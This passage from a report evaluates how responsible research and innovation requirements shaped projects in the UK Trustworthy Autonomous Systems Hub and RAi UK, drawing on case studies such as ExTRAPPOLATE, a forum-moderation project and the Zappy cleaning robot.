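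*Involving psychological therapy stakeholders in responsible research* (Andrews, Rawsthorne and colleagues, 2022) describes a reference group of 12 people: three clinical psychologists, three therapy trainers, three service managers, two patients and one carer. Nine members attended the first round of online workshops, eight the second and six the third. The project paid the patients and the carer for their time.

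The patients and the carer pointed out that the software analysed only words, so it would miss silence and tears. They worried that it might not work for autistic people or for those whose first language was not English. They also disliked the way it rated a patient's engagement as "strong" or "weak". Two of the researchers read every comment and wrote a response to it. One of them then chose five main changes, which two other members of the team checked, including a public volunteer:

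- Therapists would no longer have to check how the software had classified every line.
- The software would predict "improvement" instead of "recovery", to put less pressure on the therapist.
- It would show more clearly what the therapist should do more or less of.
- The team would explore analysing longer passages, so that the software took more account of context.
- The team would think harder about which patients and therapies the tool suited.

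The first three changes mainly help therapists. Patients had said they would worry if nobody checked the software's classifications, so the first change went against their wishes. The other two were only intentions, and the team had drawings of the screens but no working prototype to alter.

At the last workshop, the patients and the carer objected that the system still shut patients out of the feedback. Group members then asked for another meeting, where the patients and the carer said that they had expected a bigger role and that the researchers had not explained why they left out certain suggestions. Andrews and colleagues reported this candidly and concluded that they should have written a clear description of the role and let the group rank the proposals. The description would probably have helped, but a ranking might not have done much for the patients and the carer, because the professionals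 outnumbered them three to one.

The work on AutoCICS may have continued. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and Saxon (2026) assessed a ten-week programme that gave therapists automated feedback. Sam Malins worked on both projects, but the later tool may not be AutoCICS.

The patients and the carer in ExTRAPPOLATE already knew one of the researchers, and Andrews and colleagues believed this made them more willing to criticise. In earlier work, Marise Galvez Trigo had seen people tell researchers what they seemed to want to hear. In a later hub project on museum robots, people who had known the participants for years joined every workshop, which she thought helped the participants to open up.

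Her project also shows the drawback of involving people late. A robot called Lindsey had worked in a Lincoln museum since about 2018, but the researchers found that it was not very accessible to visitors who were autistic or had learning disabilities. When they asked people from these groups to help redesign the experience, most were comfortable with a robot that made its own decisions, but they objected if it tried to enforce them, for example by forbidding someone to eat chocolate.

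### What RAi UK took from the hub

RAi UK's *EDI Toolkit* states that the new programme built on the hub's EDI practices. The clearest example is its code of conduct, which covers the same kinds of events, meetings and communications as the hub's, in almost the same words. RAi UK also planned to appoint EDI ambassadors to promote EDI, whereas the hub's allies dealt with complaints.

In its EDI framework, RAi UK pays more attention to the people who take part in research. It aims to reward them fairly and promises to agree minimum standards for their treatment and to give them the results in an accessible form. It also promises equality impact assessments tailored to its work and an EDI contact for each project. The minimum standards could address some of the complaints from ExTRAPPOLATE if they cover what participants can expect to influence.

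The framework still refers to "hard-to-reach" groups, a phrase that users of the RI Cards had criticised. RAi UK calls the framework a starting point and leaves the measures of success to a separate implementation plan. The framework promises no money for involvement before a grant begins, so a team that wants patients or carers to help write its proposal may still have to pay them from another budget.

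## How far responsible innovation changed project design

In August 2021 the hub invited bids for eight to ten pump-priming grants of £50,000 to £150,000, each lasting 12 months. Applicants had to combine different disciplines, particularly the social sciences, arts and humanities, according to Horizon Digital Economy Research's notice, *TAS Hub Pump priming programme*. This condition alone could change a project's design before it started, because an engineer and a sociologist would need a question that both could work on. The notice doesn't mention RRI or EDI, although the full application form may have.

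Horizon's own rules are better documented. Stahl and colleagues report that its internal proposals had to include a section on responsible innovation, in which researchers described the challenges their project raised, how they would practise responsible innovation and encourage reflection, and which tools they would use. The TAS programme had "similar requirements" for at least one project that began before the August call. One of the two programmes also wanted every internal proposal to address EDI separately, but Stahl and colleagues don't say which.

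### The two case projects

Stahl and colleagues then examined whether extra support for RRI changed what researchers did. Their study took place in Horizon, and only part of it concerned TAS projects. A poster from Horizon Digital Economy Research (2024) lists much the same benefits and barriers as findings of the first hoRRIzon project.

Between July and September 2021, the team interviewed 14 people from two linked programmes, one on trustworthy autonomous systems and one on the ethical use of personal data. Eight were research fellows and three were senior academics. Twelve of the 14 were working on 12-month projects. Seven came from two case projects that had volunteered for closer study, one funded by Horizon and the other by the TAS programme.

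The aim was to help each case project write a detailed RRI action plan. The project's researchers filled in the ORBIT self-assessment questionnaire online on their own. They then discussed their technology in an online workshop using the Moral-IT cards, an older Nottingham deck on ethics and law. Stahl and colleagues used the results to write questions for the project leaders. But organising these activities took longer than expected, and the case projects hadn't set aside time for them. In the preprint of their article, Stahl and colleagues admitted that the work had mainly produced ideas for the next round of projects.

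The TAS-funded team was developing software to detect bullying, harassment, drug and alcohol abuse and self-harm in online forum posts, especially those by young people. A company that offers online counselling supplied the data. The interviews and exercises raised the problem that using anonymous posts by children under 13 required parental consent. The team and its partners then changed the scope of the data so that they no longer needed posts from this age group.

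Leaving out younger children is the clearest design change in the study, but it would probably have happened anyway, because parental consent is a routine concern in ethics review and data protection, and the project needed ethics approval. The discussions may have brought the decision forward. The change could also make the software worse at recognising when younger children are in trouble, if the company's forums admit them. Stahl and colleagues considered the risk in this part of the project effectively removed and did not discuss that possibility.

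The team also planned to share its academic software openly but keep some versions of the models closed, because those versions carried more risk of misuse. Half the project was a series of monthly experiments, which left time to reconsider its direction. This design was part of the team's own approach to responsible innovation. The funding requirement may have encouraged it, but it did not result from the later workshop.

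Stahl and colleagues concluded that their work "had little immediate impact on the research and innovation activities" of the case projects. They had prompted reflection but had not helped with public engagement or other practical tasks. They openly wanted to strengthen RRI in the programme, and several of the researchers they studied were co-authors, so this conclusion deserves a lot of weight. The decision about under-13s is compatible with it, because that was one choice about data in a year-long project.

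### Can RRI decide what to study?

*Responsible research and innovation in practice* (Chen, Nichele and colleagues, 2022) seems to describe the Horizon-funded case too, but more favourably. The two articles share two authors and describe the same proposal in almost the same words. Chen and colleagues argued that researchers usually treat RRI as a "safeguard" to make sure they conduct a study ethically, though some academics study RRI itself. They argued that it can also be a "driver", leading a team to research questions it would otherwise have missed.

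The project tested a new kind of survey question, in which people mark a range on a scale instead of choosing one answer. The width of the range shows how flexible or uncertain they are. For example, someone might mark 3 to 6 when asked how sweet a breakfast cereal should be. A company could then look for a recipe that suits many people.

The team realised this might be unfair to flexible customers. If men mark narrow ranges and women mark wide ones, the company could satisfy both by making something close to the men's favourite, and women would get a product further from their own favourite. Chen and colleagues called this "tolerance penalisation". One of the project's three work packages dealt with such effects, along with privacy and whether consumers would accept the method.

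The team said that their early discussions of ethics were largely prompted by the funder's emphasis on RRI and its requirement that applicants address it. This is good evidence that a proposal requirement can add to a project's content. But members of the team had been developing the survey technique for years and had already looked at differences between demographic groups. Without RRI, the project's main aim would probably still have been to find out whether the technique worked and whether businesses would use it. The case therefore supports a weaker version of the claim that RRI changed project design, since it added questions about fairness and privacy to a topic the team had already chosen.

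The project also changed how it collected and reported data:

| Change | Reason | Would it probably have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Industry participants could correct their transcripts and remove anything they wished. | They might reveal commercial strategy. | Not to this extent. The team had promised less in its ethics application. |
| The consumer sample matched the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity. | The results should represent the wider public. | Perhaps. Many surveys do this, but it cost the project a substantial sum. |
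| Consumers answered four extra questions about the method, designed to address privacy risks. | The method might collect intrusive or identifying data. | Probably not all four. The team wrote them in response to risks it had identified. |
| The team recorded its study design in a public archive. | This guards against biased interpretation of the results. | Probably. Psychologists already did this for reasons unrelated to RRI. |

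The transcript rule is the most convincing change because it went beyond what the team had promised in its ethics application and could have meant losing useful data. Chen and colleagues thought their data safeguards had made industry participants more open, but acknowledged that this was hard to verify.

They attributed several of these measures to a session with the Moral-IT cards, probably the same workshop that Stahl and colleagues ran. One article credits the session with several changes while the other reports little impact, which is odd, particularly as Elena Nichele and Christian Wagner co-wrote both. The articles may count different things as impact. Handling transcripts better is more considerate to participants, but it doesn't change the technology or what a company will do with it. Team members found the exercises very time-consuming, but afterwards thought them worthwhile and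 helpful in completing their ethics application.

### Changes to research methods

*From episteme to techne* (Leonard and Tochia, 2022) gives a more direct example from the hub, a study of university cleaners' attitudes to robots in the Trustworthy Human-Robot Teams project. The cleaners watched Zappy, a prototype robot that disinfects rooms with ultraviolet light, at work. Zappy is a large white box on wheels with an animated face. The cleaners then completed a survey and gave an interview.

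After the first set of interviews, the researchers realised that the cleaners might be tired by the time they were interviewed. Many cleaners found it hard to think about robots in general after encountering Zappy, which was big and rather slow. The team held the remaining interviews remotely on another occasion, reworded some questions and added others about trust. Chira Tochia also made a point of telling the cleaners that they were the experts. In her field notes, she had criticised herself for assuming that they would need simpler explanations than other workers.

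These changes probably improved the interviews. Tochia reported that the later ones felt more like conversations and produced richer answers. But good interviewers often revise their questions after the first few sessions, and the researchers drew heavily on feminist and sociological methods that are older than RRI. They report no change to Zappy. One cleaner, who managed a team of 29, said she would give a robot monotonous jobs such as cleaning windows. A designer could use that, but Leonard and Tochia don't record whether anyone did.

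Leonard and Tochia criticised projects that put RRI in a separate work package and leave the rest of the research unchanged. Chen and colleagues recommended a separate package, led by a specialist, as an efficient use of money. In their project, the specialist also helped plan the other two packages, which avoided much of the problem Leonard and Tochia described. A separate package does most harm when nobody else has to act on its results, as with the hub's LEGO workshops on care robots.

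Two other hub-funded projects reported on how they used RRI. *Implementing Responsible Research Innovation Prompts and Practice Cards* (2023) describes how a project on instantaneous trust used the RI Cards in a series of discussions with its team and industry partners. It proposes a way to include RRI in exploratory research, drawing on agile software development, in which programmers work in short cycles and revise their plans after each one. The team would probably have met its partners anyway, but the cards may have led them to discuss subjects that a normal progress meeting would miss. The paper isn't an independent test of the cards, because Horizon Digital Economy Research lists it among the outputs of the hub's own RRI project.

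*Jointly navigating through RRI in practice* (Moreau, Patel and Weerawardhana, 2024) describes a team with little experience of RRI that was exploring how autonomous robots could help people in emergencies. Applying RRI to the team's procedures and intended results raised complications, which led to practical recommendations for later projects. The team would have had to consider safety anyway, so RRI may have made more difference to how it handled wider social questions, which are easier to leave out. Neither paper's abstract states that RRI changed a particular piece of technology.

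### What self-reported cases can establish

Several of these accounts appeared in the hub's special issue of the *Journal of Responsible Technology*. The call for papers, Connected Everything's *Reflections on Responsible Research and Innovation for Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*, invited short reflections on RRI action plans that had succeeded or failed, as well as longer empirical studies. The editors accepted hypothetical discussions only if they included a real example. The call produced 12 papers on subjects including data from driverless cars, food-sector AI and military software for identifying people and objects that soldiers may not target.

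Perez Vallejos and colleagues gave reviewers five questions for judging the papers. The questions covered how the authors interpreted their experience, whether they described clearly what had happened, what had been good or bad about it, whether their recommendations were sensible, and how the paper related to autonomous systems. They did not ask reviewers to look for evidence that RRI had caused a change. That was reasonable for a collection of reflections, but it limits what readers can conclude about RRI's effects.

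A first-hand account can be good evidence that a team changed its plans, how it made the decision and what it gave up as a result. The account is especially credible when it embarrasses the team, as with the patients' complaints about ExTRAPPOLATE. It can't show how often such changes happen, because teams that ignored RRI had little reason to submit a paper. It is also weak evidence of what a team would have done otherwise, since the team may not know. Papers were due in December 2021, only 15 months after the hub began, so its technology had had little time to reach users.

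The editors concluded that RRI "should be an activity that fundamentally changes" how people design and conduct research. They also acknowledged that it was still unclear whether anyone could or should monitor RRI, and how to measure its effect on research outcomes. Interviewees in Stahl and colleagues' study agreed that this would be difficult. One thought an end-of-project evaluation would be useful to a team that cared about the subject, but that some people did not care.

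A useful next step would be to compare the RRI section of every funded proposal with the later study plans, ethics amendments and final designs, and to ask each team why it made any changes. This would give a better idea of how common changes were and how many affected the technology, although it wouldn't prove what RRI had caused.

### Barriers for researchers

Time was the most prominent barrier in the interviews. A 12-month project has to obtain ethics approval, recruit participants, collect data and write up the results. The TAS-funded case project held its card workshop about halfway through, when a large change would have been difficult. The schedule could also be tight before a project began. For the August 2021 call, the hub announced awards in February 2022, and projects had to start between 1 March and 1 April.

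Researchers were also unsure what funders and universities expected. EPSRC asked for an RRI section of no more than 200 words in some applications. One interviewee, who had no training, had written an unsuccessful application using only online guidance on the AREA framework and "had to guess what it was". The same person described the exercise as "funding driven", since applicants think about what reviewers want to read. Industry partners often worked to different timetables from academics, which added another difficulty.

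Many people worried that RRI would become a box-ticking exercise. But one interviewee said that researchers get time for ethics forms because the forms are compulsory, while they may not get time to think about the wider outcomes of their work. Making RRI compulsory could therefore give researchers more time for it, but also encourage them to write whatever will satisfy the funder. Requiring a budget for specific activities, as in RAi UK's action plans, might reduce that risk. Other interviewees suggested an RRI prize, or paying a colleague to spend a quarter of their time running regular discussions.

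### Support from the programme

Stahl and colleagues argued that a research programme is often the best place to provide support. A single project is too short, and a university's policies have to cover everything from medicine to history. A programme can explain what RRI means in its own field, offer suitable training and maintain relationships with companies and patient groups. It can also fund work before a project starts and after it ends. Researchers often move from one project to another, so a lesson learned too late for one can still influence the next.

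This argument fits the experience of the smart-mirror team, which had to rely on existing patient groups. But the support in this study had little immediate effect, even though it came from within a programme and went to volunteers who had written RRI into their proposals. The study also had no comparison with a programme that lacked such support. The case for programmes is plausible, but the support has to arrive before the important decisions are made, and researchers need time to use it.

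Programmes also end, and their staff may leave. RAi UK has tried to apply these lessons. It has a lead and a coordinator for RRI, and every project must name its own RRI lead. Stahl and colleagues say their findings partly inspired this approach. This is a traceable effect of the research on how a programme supports projects, but it may or may not change what those projects design.

RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), written with the European Trustworthy AI Association, found that developers still rarely gave users a meaningful part in creating AI systems. It described moving the methods of hubs such as TAS into mainstream industry practice as a significant challenge.

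At RAi UK's Manchester workshop in November 2025, one team said it had included elements of RRI and ethics in the design of its technology. Many projects had also benefited from clear leadership on RRI and EDI. But participants felt that much of this work went unrecognised, as an interviewee in the Horizon study had complained four years earlier. They wanted credit for it alongside their immediate research outputs. RAi UK can give researchers training and a coordinator, but universities decide whether this work counts towards a permanent job.
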